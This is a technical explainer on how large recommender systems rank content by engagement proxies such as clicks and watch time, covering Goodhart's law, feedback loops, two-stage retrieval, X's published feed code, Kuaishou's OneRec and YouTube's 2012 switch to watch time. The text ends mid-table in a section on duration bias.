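# Proxy targets in large-scale recommender systems: how predicting clicks or watch time shapes what people see, and the feedback loops that follow

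## What does a recommender system predict, and why is that a proxy?

A recommender system is software that chooses which items from a large collection to show each person. The items may be videos, posts, songs, news stories or products. Unlike a search engine, a recommender usually works without a typed query, using what the platform has recorded about the person and the current context. Recommenders fill the feeds of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X, and they choose much of what people see on YouTube, Netflix and Amazon.

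Most large platforms' recommender systems predict how a person will behave towards each item, then put the items with the highest predictions at the top. Instagram and Twitter moved to this method from simpler ones in 2016, and Reddit did so in 2021, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which drew on a workshop with staff from seven major platforms. *BONSAI* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2026) describes it as still the norm. The predicted behaviour is a proxy, meaning a measurable quantity that stands in for something the platform cannot observe, in this case whether the person is well served by what they see.

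### From a log to a ranked list

A recommender system starts with a log of impressions, each of which is one showing of one item to one person. The platform records who saw what, when, and where on the screen, then adds what the person did, such as scrolling past, clicking, watching for four minutes or sharing. This recorded behaviour is generally called engagement. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), a survey by researchers from universities, industry and civil society, defines engagement more narrowly, as behaviour in the ordinary course of using a platform that people think correlates with value to the user, the platform or someone else. That definition makes engagement an indicator of value, so we shouldn't expect the two to coincide.

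Next, engineers pick a target, the outcome the model will predict, such as "a click on this impression" or "minutes watched". Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions match the logged outcomes. If people with similar histories clicked on similar videos in 4 of every 100 impressions, the prediction should be near 0.04. When someone opens the app, a first stage that takes little compute cuts the catalogue to some hundreds or thousands of candidates, and the model scores and sorts those.

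*On component interactions in two-stage recommender systems* (Hron, Krauth and colleagues, 2021) expresses the goal as a formula. Let *x* be the context (the person's history and anything else on record), *a* an item, and *r* the feedback that follows if the system shows *a*. The model estimates the average feedback, E[*r* | *x*, *a*], and the system should choose items to maximize this average. The paper's examples of *r* are a rating, a click and watch time. The formula works with any of these, so whoever chooses *r* decides what the system tries to maximize.

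Before releasing a new model to everyone, the platform usually runs an A/B test. It randomly assigns some people to the new model, leaves the others on the old one, and compares the two groups. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the new model.

Platforms are often accused of "maximising engagement", a phrase that can mean four different things, according to Cunningham and colleagues. A company may set a headline goal such as revenue or daily active users. A team may have a goal for six to twelve months and check its progress against a group of people who never received its changes. A launch test typically runs for one or two weeks and measures clicks, impressions and perhaps quality. The ranking formula contains probabilities, such as the chance that a particular person clicks on a particular item. A company can therefore sincerely aim for loyalty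 over years and still rank each day's feed largely by the chance of a click.

### Why platforms predict behaviour and not benefit

Economists separate revealed preference, what a person's behaviour suggests they want, from stated preference, what they say they want. Recommenders rely mostly on revealed preference. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) points out that the "revealed preferences" in such systems are usually inferred from watch time, views, likes and comments, which are also called engagement. Inferring preferences this way assumes that people do what they want to do, an assumption that models of inconsistent choice drop.

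There are still strong practical reasons to predict behaviour. Behavioural data arrives in enormous volume, within seconds of the impression, and costs almost nothing to record. Platforms survey only a very small fraction of their users, and paid raters are expensive. Benefit is even harder to measure. The log doesn't show whether a cooking video led to a better dinner or a late evening of clips led to a bad morning, and any effect that does show up months later can't be tied to a particular item. Each training example needs an outcome, and for benefit that outcome is almost always missing. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* lists long-term well-being as a major open problem, which involves defining it, measuring it in a running product, and optimising for something that unfolds over months or years.

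The delay matters even for a company that cares only about its own metrics. Drawing on leaked documents and a journalist's book, Cunningham and colleagues describe a Facebook experiment that gave a random group of users a ranking formula with fewer quality terms, which push down content such as clickbait. After a month, these users were more active than others on most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions, but after two years they were less active. A two-week launch test would have favoured the formula that led to less activity in the long run.

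Platforms that sell advertising are selling their users' attention, and El Malki and colleagues think this also gives these platforms a strong financial incentive to optimise for engagement.

Engagement is still some evidence of value, because people do click on things they like. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues in which personalised rankings produced substantial gains for consumers over a bestseller list, though some people gained much more than others. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, estimates how much engagement personalisation adds but avoids precise claims about welfare, because the mechanisms behind the same choices can have different welfare interpretations. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) gives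 everyday examples of why such caution is needed: a person may reply to a post out of anger, click to find out what it is about, or watch something addictive out of temptation. The paper proposes treating value as a hidden quantity for which each behaviour supplies some evidence, with a "like" supplying more than a click.

### Three videos

This invented example shows how much depends on the choice of target. A platform has one slot to fill and three candidate videos, and its predictions for all three are exactly right. The last two columns are averages per impression.

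| Video | Chance of a click | Minutes watched per click | Viewers glad they watched | Expected minutes | Expected minutes viewers are glad of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 1 | 20% | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| B | 4% | 8 | 45% | 0.32 | 0.144 |
| C | 3% | 6 | 90% | 0.18 | 0.162 |

Expected minutes are the chance of a click times the minutes per click. For B, that is 0.04 × 8 = 0.32 minutes. The last column is expected minutes times the share of viewers who are glad, which assumes that glad viewers watch as long as others.

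A platform that ranks by clicks shows A, and one that ranks by expected minutes shows B. YouTube made this kind of change in 2012, when it began using watch time alongside clicks. A platform that could rank by the minutes people are glad they spent would show C. The results differ because each platform ranks by a different quantity, and better predictions would not change them, since the predictions here are already perfect.

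One proxy is also much worse than the other. Picking A yields about an eighth of the glad minutes that C would have brought, while picking B yields almost nine tenths. Objecting to a target because it is a proxy is therefore a weak criticism unless someone says how large the loss is. Nobody can calculate that loss from a real log, because the log doesn't record whether people were glad.

That column also depends on a choice about what to count. If we count glad viewers instead of glad minutes, C has 27 per thousand impressions, A has 20 and B has 18, so C still wins but A now beats B. Choosing "what people value" as the goal doesn't settle whether a long video that someone enjoyed should count for more than a short one. *What are you optimizing for?* (2021) describes how platforms settle such questions in practice. They name an outcome as a concept, turn the concept into a metric, and use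 the metric to adjust the ranking, leaving something out at each step.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it "for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the better-known wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) give recommenders that maximise clicks or watch time as a large-scale example of this problem.

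The adage covers two different failures. In one, the proxy was an imperfect measure all along. Even before anyone ranked by clicks, video A's click rate was a poor guide to whether people would be glad they watched it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Height is only loosely correlated with ability, so the tallest candidate may not be the best. The error can also run in one direction for a whole group of people. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* gives the example that if older users read more slowly, time spent on an article will overstate how satisfied they are. A better measure helps with this kind of failure.

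The other failure comes from selection. A proxy may track the goal well across a whole catalogue and badly among the handful of items that score highest, and those are the ones people see. To show how, El-Mhamdi and Hoang write the measure as

M = G + ξ

where G is the true goal, M the measure and ξ (the Greek letter xi) the discrepancy between them. An item can reach a very high M through a high G or through a large ξ, and choosing the top of M collects both kinds.

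The damage from selecting on a proxy depends on how its errors are distributed. If the goal G and the error ξ are independent and normally distributed, and the measure M has a correlation of 0.9 with G over all items, that correlation drops to about 0.54 among the top 1% by M and about 0.47 among the top 0.1%. M is then a mediocre guide to which of the top items is best, but those items are still very good. The average G in the top 1% is 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.7 when selecting on G itself. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this pattern benign because the average G of the selected items keeps rising as selection gets stricter, even though the correlation goes to zero.

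When the errors in a score are heavy-tailed, extreme errors turn up far more often than under the bell curve, so an extreme score is more likely to come from an extreme error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when further selection no longer helps the goal, and strong when further selection harms it because the score and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scorers. The strong form can appear when the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal. They suggest that selecting a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) may then be counterproductive, where ρ is the overall correlation between the score and the goal. For ρ = 0.9, that fraction is roughly the top half of all options. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a ρ of 0.99995, and a feed that shows ten items out of ten million selects the top millionth.

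Selecting on a proxy does more harm if bad items have the largest errors. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case where a low goal value G makes a huge error ξ more likely, and prove that harder selection on the proxy M then drives the expected value of G down to its minimum. Clickbait is a natural comparison, since the most enticing headlines lead to the least satisfying content.

These theorems assume particular distributions, so they do not establish which case a real feed falls under. Majka and El-Mhamdi list measuring the tails in real applications as future work. Until someone does this for clicks or watch time, Goodhart's law is a reason to check whether hard selection harms the goal, but it does not prove that it does.

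*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's classification of Goodhart effects into four types. They call the plain gap between proxy and goal "regressional". In the "extremal" type, the relationship between the two changes at extreme values. Longer viewing may well go with more interest in ordinary sessions, but a nine-hour session may mean a television left on in an empty room. In the "causal" type, proxy and goal move together but neither causes the other. For example, autoplay could add watch time without making any video better. In the "adversarial" type, people game the measure. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Facebook found in 2019 that administrators outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular American identity-based groups and pages, and that their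 main tactic was to repost copied material with high engagement rates.

### The log after the first ranking

In a running system, the log of people's behavior depends partly on what the system shows them. Suppose the platform ranks by clicks and puts video A first. Over the next week, A gets most of the impressions and so most of the new rows in the log. Video C gets few, so when the engineers retrain the model, they have little new evidence about the video people would have been most glad to have watched. Creators can also see what did well and make more of it.

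Platforms regularly retrain live systems on new data that the recommendations themselves have influenced, which *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2018) calls a feedback loop. A click on A now reflects both the person's taste and A's place at the top of the page, and it is hard to tell how much is due to each. Testing a replacement model on old data does not solve the problem because, as Chaney and colleagues point out, such data favours models that resemble the one that produced it.

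## How are millions of items cut down to the few a person sees?

A platform's most accurate model is usually far too slow to run on the whole catalogue each time someone opens the app. Most large recommenders therefore use a faster calculation to pick out candidates, then run the accurate model only on those. Engineers call the first stage candidate generation, or retrieval, and the second stage ranking. In 2021, Hron and colleagues listed YouTube, LinkedIn and Pinterest among the platforms that used this design, and X's published code uses it as of 2026.

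### The cost of scoring everything

X's system scans more than 100 million posts and narrows them to about 1,500, according to Business Today's *Decoding X's algorithm* (January 2026). *OneRec Technical Report* (OneRec Team, 2025) reports that Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, has to answer more than 400,000 requests per second, each in under half a second.

Suppose a platform has X's catalogue and Kuaishou's traffic. Its ranking model needs 10 million multiplications to score one post for one person, the simpler calculation needs 128, and one chip performs 100 trillion multiplications a second. These three figures are invented, and only the comparison matters.

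| Method | Multiplications per request | Chips needed for 400,000 requests a second |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking model on all 100 million posts | 1,000 trillion | 4 million |
| Cheap calculation on all posts, then ranking model on 1,500 | 28 billion | about 110 |

The two-stage version needs about 36,000 times less computing. Each stage uses about half of that smaller amount, so a ranking model ten times as large could score only about a tenth as many candidates unless the platform bought more chips.

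The first stage needs little computation per request because the platform does most of it in advance. Hron and colleagues explain that the platform can usually compute a list of numbers for every item ahead of time, and then only has to compare those lists with the person's when a request arrives. A ranking model often takes in facts about the person and the item together, so the platform has to run it separately for every pair.

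### YouTube's design of 2016

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, a well-known paper by three Google engineers (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016), describes this design as YouTube used it ten years ago, with one deep neural network for candidate generation and another for ranking. The earlier candidate generator used matrix factorisation, which gives each person and each video a list of numbers and multiplies the two lists together. According to the study notes *Covington 2016*, the new network generalised this method because it could combine any facts about a person in non-linear ways.

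The engineers treated candidate generation as a classification problem. An image classifier might pick one label out of a thousand. YouTube's network had to pick, out of millions of videos, the one that a person watched at a particular moment. Each video was a label of its own, as the lecture slides of del Río (2016), in *deep neural networks for youtube recommendations*, set out. A classifier of this kind usually computes the probability of video *i* as

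P(*i*) = exp(u · vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(u · vⱼ)

where u is an embedding of the person and vᵢ an embedding of the video. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a person or an item, so that likely matches lie close together. The dot in u · vᵢ stands for the dot product: multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results. The sum in the lower half runs over every video in the catalogue, which makes the probabilities add up to one.

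That sum is a problem during training because the network would have to go through millions of videos for each example. YouTube's engineers instead compared the watched video with a small random sample of the others, known as sampled negatives. The reading notes *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (2025) list this among the system's main techniques. Training raises the dot product between the person and the watched video, and lowers it for the sampled ones. But the person usually never saw the sampled videos, so their being unwatched is only weak evidence of dislike.

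When a request arrives, the system can skip calculating the probabilities. The sum is the same for every video, so the most probable videos are those with the largest dot products. Finding them is called nearest-neighbour search. An exact search of 100 million items takes 100 million comparisons, but an approximate one takes far fewer. For example, a platform could sort its items in advance into 10,000 groups of 10,000 similar items. It would then compare the person with the 10,000 group centres, and afterwards with the 200,000 items in the 20 closest groups. This takes only 210,000 comparisons, but it misses any good item outside those 20 groups.

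YouTube's first stage passed on hundreds of videos. The ranking network then sorted them by expected watch time.

### Two towers and a dot product

Many current systems use a two-tower model for retrieval. One network, the user tower, turns a person's history into an embedding. The other, the item tower, turns an item's features into an embedding. Because these features include things like text or author, the item tower can produce an embedding for a new post that nobody has clicked on yet.

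Suppose the user tower gives someone the embedding (0.9, 0.1, 0.4). Real embeddings usually have a hundred or more numbers, which are set during training and have no named meanings.

| Item | Embedding | Dot product with the person |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking lesson | (0.8, 0.0, 0.5) | 0.72 + 0.00 + 0.20 = 0.92 |
| Food documentary | (0.5, 0.2, 0.9) | 0.45 + 0.02 + 0.36 = 0.83 |
| Football highlights | (0.1, 0.9, 0.2) | 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.08 = 0.26 |

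If the first stage has room for two items, the football highlights drop out. If these three items were the whole catalogue, the classification formula would turn the scores into probabilities of 41%, 38% and 21%. The score depends on an embedding's length as well as its direction. Doubling every number in the football highlights' embedding would double their score with everyone, so an embedding's length can reflect an item's general popularity.

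The weakness of a two-tower model is that it combines information about the person and the item only in that last multiplication. Someone might love one comedian's short clips but never finish her hour-long shows, and have the opposite habit with every other comedian. A ranking model that takes in the person's history and the candidate together can detect this exception. A two-tower model has to fit all of a person's exceptions into one list of numbers before it considers any particular item.

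### One request on X

X's "For You" feed is the best documented current case. The company first published its feed code in 2023 but never updated it, according to Social Media Today. X released the code for a new system in January 2026 and extended it on 15 May. The documentation for the May version (X, 2026) describes each step between opening the app and seeing a feed.

The system first fetches the person's recent likes, replies and other actions, and the list of accounts they follow. Two sources then supply most of the candidates. Thunder keeps recent posts from all users in memory and returns those from followed accounts in under a millisecond. Phoenix retrieval, a two-tower model, searches posts from all other accounts and returns those with the largest dot products.

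Next, the system looks up each candidate's text, media, author and video length. Ten filters remove duplicates, old posts, the person's own posts, posts from blocked or muted accounts, posts with muted keywords, posts the person has already seen, and paywalled posts they can't open. Most of these are simple yes-or-no checks, so it makes sense to run them before the compute-heavy model.

The ranking model, also part of Phoenix, is a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models. X adapted the model from Grok-1, a language model released by its sister company xAI. For each post, the model predicts how likely the user is to take each of fifteen actions, including liking, replying, clicking, blocking the author and reporting the post. A weighted sum of these probabilities gives the post a single score.

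A transformer normally uses attention to relate each element of its input to all the others. X restricts attention so that each candidate post is scored using the person's history but not the other candidates. A post therefore gets the same score whichever posts are scored with it, and X can store the score and reuse it. However, the scores don't account for repetition. If five posts report the same goal in the same match, all five can get high scores, even though the person may want only one of them.

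Later rules make up for some of this. X lowers the scores of further posts by the same author and adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the person doesn't follow. It then keeps the highest-scoring posts. A last check removes deleted posts, spam, violent material and extra branches of the same conversation.

X claims to have removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" from the system. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* contrasts this with competing platforms, which typically rely heavily on manual tuning. The claim makes sense for the ranking model, which learns relevance from a person's past actions. It applies less to the feed as a whole, because people still wrote the twelve filters, the author rule and the adjustment for unfollowed accounts.

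### What X published later, and what is missing

The May release included only a small version of Phoenix, with two layers and embeddings of 256 numbers. Outsiders could run it but couldn't use it to reproduce X's feed. In July, Elon Musk promised to open the platform's codebase. Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*, wrote that earlier offers of transparency had fallen short.

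A much fuller release followed on 13 August 2026. It contains the code X uses to train and run Phoenix in production, the weights in its scoring formula and the code of its visibility filters, according to Antipov (2026) in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian trade press article. The release also shows another retrieval method, SimClusters, working alongside Phoenix. Keith Coleman, a vice-president of product at X, described the release as the central code that fetches posts and arranges them into a person's feed, according to Pensler in *Auf GitHub*.

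The August code gives numerical values for rules that the May documentation only named. A post must be less than 48 hours old. Posts from accounts the person doesn't follow have their scores multiplied by 0.75, so they need a score a third higher to rank equally with posts from followed accounts. The factor for repeated authors shrinks with each appearance, with a decay of 0.5 and a floor of 0.25. Another component then reorders the feed to make neighbouring posts less similar, which sacrifices some predicted engagement. A boost for small authors can lift posts with few impressions to around fifteenth or sixteenth place, with settings that include a limit of 1,000 followers and a maximum age of 24 hours. Antipov cautions that part of this depends on which experimental group an account is in.

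The visibility filters can greatly reduce a post's reach without the author noticing. Posts with certain labels, such as one for suspected spam, can stay visible to the author's followers while the system stops recommending them to strangers. The author keeps getting reactions from followers but gets few views from anyone else.

*What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the code, lists important parts that remain private: the trained numbers inside the live Phoenix model, its search indexes, the advertising auction, some rule files and the prompts for Grox, X's system for classifying content. Antipov notes that X supplies synthetic data and reduced configurations for experiments. Outsiders can therefore read most of the rules, but they can't compute the score that the live system would give a particular post.

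The published code may also be out of date again. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* describes two more changes that Musk announced in October 2026. A new ranking model better predicts how long someone will spend on a post, and a new retrieval model looks for posts that people read to the end. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* notes that X hasn't explained how far the rollout has gone or how much the new models count compared with existing signals.

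### When good stages work badly together

Musk's announcement shows that each stage has its own target, and the two targets can conflict. Suppose a platform trains its ranking model to predict whether viewers will be glad they watched, but trains its retrieval model on clicks. A video that people enjoy but seldom click on may never reach the ranking model, even if that model would have scored it highly. More generally, if retrieval includes the best item in 70 out of 100 requests, even a perfect ranking model can show the best item in only those 70.

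Hron and colleagues turned this limit into a formula. They call the loss "regret", meaning the reward that a system missed by not showing the best item. Their systems have several candidate generators, or nominators, each of which proposes one item from its own part of the catalogue. The total splits exactly in two:

regret = (best item in the catalogue − best candidate) + (best candidate − item shown)

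The nominators cause the first gap and the ranking model causes the second.

The researchers ran experiments on artificial data and a set of Amazon product texts, where a system earned a reward for picking one of the product's categories. All the models were linear. The ranking model had access to every feature, and each nominator to a random portion of them. The two-stage systems did significantly better than a nominator's model alone, and on the Amazon data they improved as the number of nominators grew. Most of the loss came from the nominators when there were few of them, and from the ranking model when there were many.

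Chance explains part of this improvement. About a tenth of the available choices were correct, so ten nominators guessing at random would propose at least one correct answer about 65% of the time. Good items are usually rarer in a real catalogue. If only one item in 10,000 suits a person very well, 1,500 random candidates would include such an item about 14% of the time. A large candidate set can therefore make up for a weak first stage only when good items are common.

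Hron and colleagues also proved that a system of nominators and a ranking model can fail badly. In their smallest example, three items bring average rewards of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. One nominator can propose only item 1. The other chooses between items 2 and 3, but it lacks one of the three features, and the remaining features of item 1 are the exact opposite of item 3's. Suppose this second nominator is a linear model trained on feedback from all three items. It has to predict opposite rewards for items 1 and 3, so it can't fit both 0.25 and 1. Its best fit predicts 0.375 for item 3 and the correct 0.5 for item 2, so it proposes item 2. The ranking model correctly picks item 2 over item 1, but the person gets half the reward that item 3 would have brought. More data won't help, because the nominator already has the best fit its features allow.

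Training each nominator only on feedback about its own items works here, but the paper also gives a four-item case where this fails and training on feedback about all items succeeds, so neither method is safe in general. Training the ranking model separately is less risky, because its contribution to the regret stays small if it performs well on every set of candidates.

The researchers claim that a recommender with separately trained nominators can end up performing no better than random recommendations. They constructed this worst case by dividing items among the nominators in a way they describe as essentially adversarial. They had no access to a production system, so the result doesn't show how often this happens in practice. As a fix, they suggest letting the system learn which nominator should handle which items. On the Amazon data, this beat a random division in most settings, but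 not when training examples were scarce.

### Systems that generate recommendations with one model

Kuaishou's OneRec Team tried to eliminate the separate stages. The team complained that hundreds of goals, from users, creators and the platform, entered the old system at different points and conflicted with each other. They also found that more than half of the computing resources for serving recommendations went to communication and storage.

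Their system, OneRec, generates recommendations much as a language model generates text. It gives each video three codes, from coarse to fine. An algorithm groups similar videos and uses the group's number as the first code. It then groups the videos by the differences that remain to get the second code, and repeats this step for the third. Each code has 8,192 possible values, which gives about 550 billion combinations, far more than there are videos. The model takes in a person's history and generates the codes of a suitable video one at a time. Each step is a choice among 8,192 values, so the model doesn't have to score the whole catalogue. Some combinations match no video, so the engineers added a separate training reward for generating valid ones.

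*OneRec* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reported that the system's first version raised watch time by 1.6% in Kuaishou's main feed. A later version handled about a quarter of all requests and increased the time people spent in the main app by 0.54% and in its Lite version by 1.24%. The OneRec Team put its running cost at 10.6% of the old system's. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) attributes the saving to eliminating communication and data storage between stages. All these figures come from the company's own tests.

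Another survey, *GR-LLMs* (2025), calls a system end-to-end if its output is already ranked and can fully replace the old sequence of stages, and counts OneRec as one. In practice, the later version of OneRec still has something like a second stage. It generates 512 videos, and a separate model can then pick the best. The gains in time spent came with this selection step, and without it OneRec roughly matched the system it replaced.

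OneRec doesn't remove the need for a target either. In its first phase of training, the model learns to predict which video comes next in the log. The OneRec Team points out that the old recommender had chosen what people saw in that log, so a model that only imitates it can't do much better than the old system. The engineers therefore add a second phase, with a reward that they call the P-Score. A neural network computes this score for each person and video, and it learns to do so from whether people clicked, watched, watched for a long time or liked. The engineers set how much each of these actions counts. For a sample of users, OneRec generates 512 videos, and each video's P-Score is compared with the group:

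Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average r) / standard deviation of r

Here rᵢ is the P-Score of video *i*. Training makes videos with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. The P-Score is built from engagement, so the model is still trained on a proxy. In the team's tests, raising the number of generated videos from 8 to 512 lifted the P-Score from 0.08 to 0.34, but this doesn't show whether people were better served.

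*OneMall* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, January 2026) describes a system for Kuaishou's online shopping that keeps retrieval and ranking separate but trains them together. The ranking model scores the items that the retrieval model generates, and the retrieval model learns to generate items with higher scores. This addresses the mismatch between the stages that Hron and colleagues warned about. However, if the ranking model's target is a poor proxy, the retrieval model will learn to optimize for it too.

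## What changes when the target is minutes watched instead of clicks?

In March 2012 YouTube stopped choosing recommendations mainly by how many views they would produce and began choosing them by how long people would watch. Most of what outsiders know about the change comes from YouTube, particularly from Cristos Goodrow, the engineering director who ran its search and recommendations.

### YouTube's switch in 2012

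Goodrow later wrote on YouTube's blog that when the company began building recommendations in 2008, it ranked videos by popularity on a single "Trending" page. Few people watched those videos. In 2011 YouTube launched a machine-learning system to maximise video views, and views rose sharply. Goodrow told Tandon in a Businessworld interview that the team was very happy until it looked at whole sessions and saw that some with more views seemed to be the worst experiences for the viewer.

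His example was a person searching for a boxing match. The top result had a compelling thumbnail, but the video showed someone talking about the fight. The person gave up after 30 seconds or a minute and tried another, clicking on four videos before reaching the fight itself. The system counted each of these clicks as a success, so it learned to show more videos like these.

Suppose the person watched each of the four misleading videos for 30 seconds and the real fight for ten minutes. A system that counts views gives all five videos equal credit, and it scores this session five times as high as one where the person finds the fight at once. If the system counts minutes instead, the real fight gets twenty times the credit of each misleading video.

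YouTube made the switch on 15 March 2012, and daily views immediately fell by about 20%, according to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015). Some creators phoned the company to complain. Goodrow recalled one who had quit his job to make what Goodrow considered misleading videos and now feared he couldn't pay his mortgage. The March change covered suggested videos, and later that year YouTube announced that it had started adjusting search rankings in the same way.

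In an August 2012 blog post explaining its reasons, YouTube argued that people who watch more are probably happier with what they find, that creators gain more engaged audiences, and that more viewing creates more opportunities for revenue. The post also compared YouTube with television, which the average household watched for several hours a day. Business Insider described the advertising motive more directly, saying that longer viewing gives YouTube more chances to insert an advertisement. The company therefore had a commercial reason to prefer minutes to clicks, whether or not minutes were a better guide to what viewers valued.

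Almost all the evidence about the results comes from YouTube itself. Business Insider printed a chart of the fall in views, but Goodrow himself reported that as many people visited the site as before and that watch time grew significantly. He also told Tandon that most videos with misleading titles and thumbnails began to disappear. For the search change, YouTube mentioned positive experimental results without giving numbers. Watch time should rise when a system starts to maximise it, so the increase is weak evidence that viewers were better off. The disappearance of misleading videos would be stronger evidence, but none of these accounts includes a figure for it.

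One outside study, Wilson's *Clickbait Works! The secret to getting views with the YouTube algorithm*, seems to contradict the company. Using data that YouTube began giving creators in 2018, Wilson found that click-through rate, the share of impressions that lead to a click, was by far the best predictor of how many views a new video got from recommendations. Part of this relationship is automatic, because each view from a recommendation is a click on it. The finding is also compatible with a watch-time target. If a better thumbnail raises a video's click-through rate from 2% to 4% and viewers stay as long as before, its expected minutes watched per impression double. A watch-time target still rewards attractive thumbnails, though it penalises those whose viewers leave within seconds.

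The switch also gave creators a new measure to aim at. In an August 2012 post, YouTube warned against two tactics that creators had described to it. Some were shortening their videos so that viewers would finish a larger share, and others were lengthening them to collect more minutes. YouTube argued that neither would reliably work because its system favoured videos that led to longer sessions on the site, including whatever the viewer watched next.

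### How to get minutes out of a yes-or-no model

The method that YouTube's engineers published in 2016 predicts only the time a person will spend on one video if the site shows it. This is hard to learn because people click on very few of the thumbnails they see, so nearly every impression in the log has a watch time of zero, while a few have hundreds of seconds.

Covington, Adams and Sargin adapted logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Ordinary logistic regression would estimate the probability *p* of a click from the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). If 5 of 100 impressions lead to a click, the odds are 5 to 95, or about 0.053.

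The engineers changed how much each training example counts. An impression that someone clicked on and watched for 300 seconds gets a weight of 300, as if the log held 300 copies of it. An impression without a click gets a weight of 1. Suppose there are *N* impressions and *k* clicks, and that Tᵢ is the number of seconds watched after click *i*. The weighted clicks add up to the total watch time, and the unclicked impressions add up to *N* − *k*, so the model learns

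odds = (Σᵢ Tᵢ) / (N − k)

Dividing the top and bottom by *N* gives

odds = (Σᵢ Tᵢ / N) / (1 − k/N) = E[T] / (1 − p)

Here E[*T*] is the expected watch time per impression, counting unclicked impressions as zero, and *p* is now the click rate *k*/*N*. If clicks are rare, 1 − *p* is close to 1, so the odds nearly equal the expected watch time. The following table shows this for 100 impressions where each click leads to 300 seconds of viewing.

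| | 5 clicks | 50 clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Total watch time | 1,500 s | 15,000 s |
| Impressions without a click | 95 | 50 |
| Odds the model learns | 15.8 | 300 |
| True watch time per impression | 15 s | 150 s |

With 5 clicks per 100 impressions, the estimate is about 5% too high, and with 50 it is twice the true value. *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (Zhan, Pei and colleagues, 2022) assumes a click rate of around 1% for YouTube, which would make the estimate about 1% too high.

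Logistic regression works with the logarithm of the odds. To serve recommendations, YouTube raised *e* to the power of the model's output, which gives the odds, and used the result as an estimate of watch time in seconds. The tutorial *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression* tests this estimate on simulated data. With clicks on 0.1% of 100,000 impressions, the estimate matched the true average almost exactly, but with clicks on half of them, it was 12.6 seconds, twice the true average of 6.3.

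The inflation can change the ranking because it varies with each video's click rate. If 80% of people click on one video and watch for 10 seconds, and 40% click on another and watch for 30 seconds, the true averages are 8 and 12 seconds per impression, so the second should rank higher. But the model's odds are 40 for the first and 20 for the second, so it ranks the first higher. When click rates are a few per cent, such reversals happen only between videos whose true averages are nearly equal.

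YouTube still uses watch time per impression. Since December 2025, creators have been able to test alternative titles for a video as well as thumbnails, and the tool picks the winner by that measure, according to PPC Land.

### Feeds that play automatically

TikTok and Kuaishou fill the screen with one video that starts automatically, so every impression is a view. The number of unclicked impressions, *N* − *k*, is therefore zero, and the 2016 formula, which divides by it, is undefined.

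Zhan and colleagues, most of whom worked at Kuaishou, adapted the method by replacing the click with a watch-time threshold. They counted a view as positive if it lasted longer than 60% of all views in the training data, and negative otherwise. About 40% of views are therefore positive, which makes the odds about 1/(1 − 0.4), or 1.67, times too high on average. To correct for this, they used a second model to predict the chance that a view will pass the threshold, and multiplied the odds by one minus that chance. However, the weights still leave out the time people spend on views below the threshold.

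This workaround has performed inconsistently. On Kuaishou's data, its average error was more than twice that of a model trained directly on watch time, although it put slightly more pairs of videos in the right order. In a test by researchers at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, its average error was about the same as the direct model's, but it ordered pairs less accurately than chance. The two teams used different data and their own implementations. YouTube's original setting, where clicks are rare, does not have this problem.

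Other teams have dropped the weighting. *Tweedie Regression for Video Recommendation System* (2025) models watch time with a Tweedie distribution, which suits amounts that are often exactly zero and otherwise positive, such as insurance claims. The researchers report that viewing time and revenue rose substantially in an online test.

An accurate prediction of average watch time can hide large differences between viewers. *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (2026) describes watch time on short-video platforms as a mixture of quick skips, partial views, completions and replays. A video with an average of 30 seconds could be one that everyone watches for 30 seconds, or one that half the viewers leave immediately and the rest watch for a minute. A platform might want to treat these videos differently, since the second annoys half its viewers. Researchers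 therefore now often predict the full distribution of watch times. *Beyond a Scalar* (2026) addresses the next step, passing more than a single number from the watch-time model to the system that computes the final score.

### Long videos and short videos

Someone can watch a 20-second video for at most 20 seconds without replaying it, but might watch a five-minute video for a minute before losing interest. Researchers call the resulting advantage of long videos duration bias. Dividing watch time by the video's length, the obvious remedy, gives the completion rate, which favours short videos instead. Four invented videos show both problems.

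| Video | Length | Average watch time | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good clip | 20 s | 18 s | 90% |
| Poor clip | 20 s | 12 s | 60% |
| Good documentary | 300 s | 120 s | 40% |
| Poor documentary | 300 s | 60 s | 20% |

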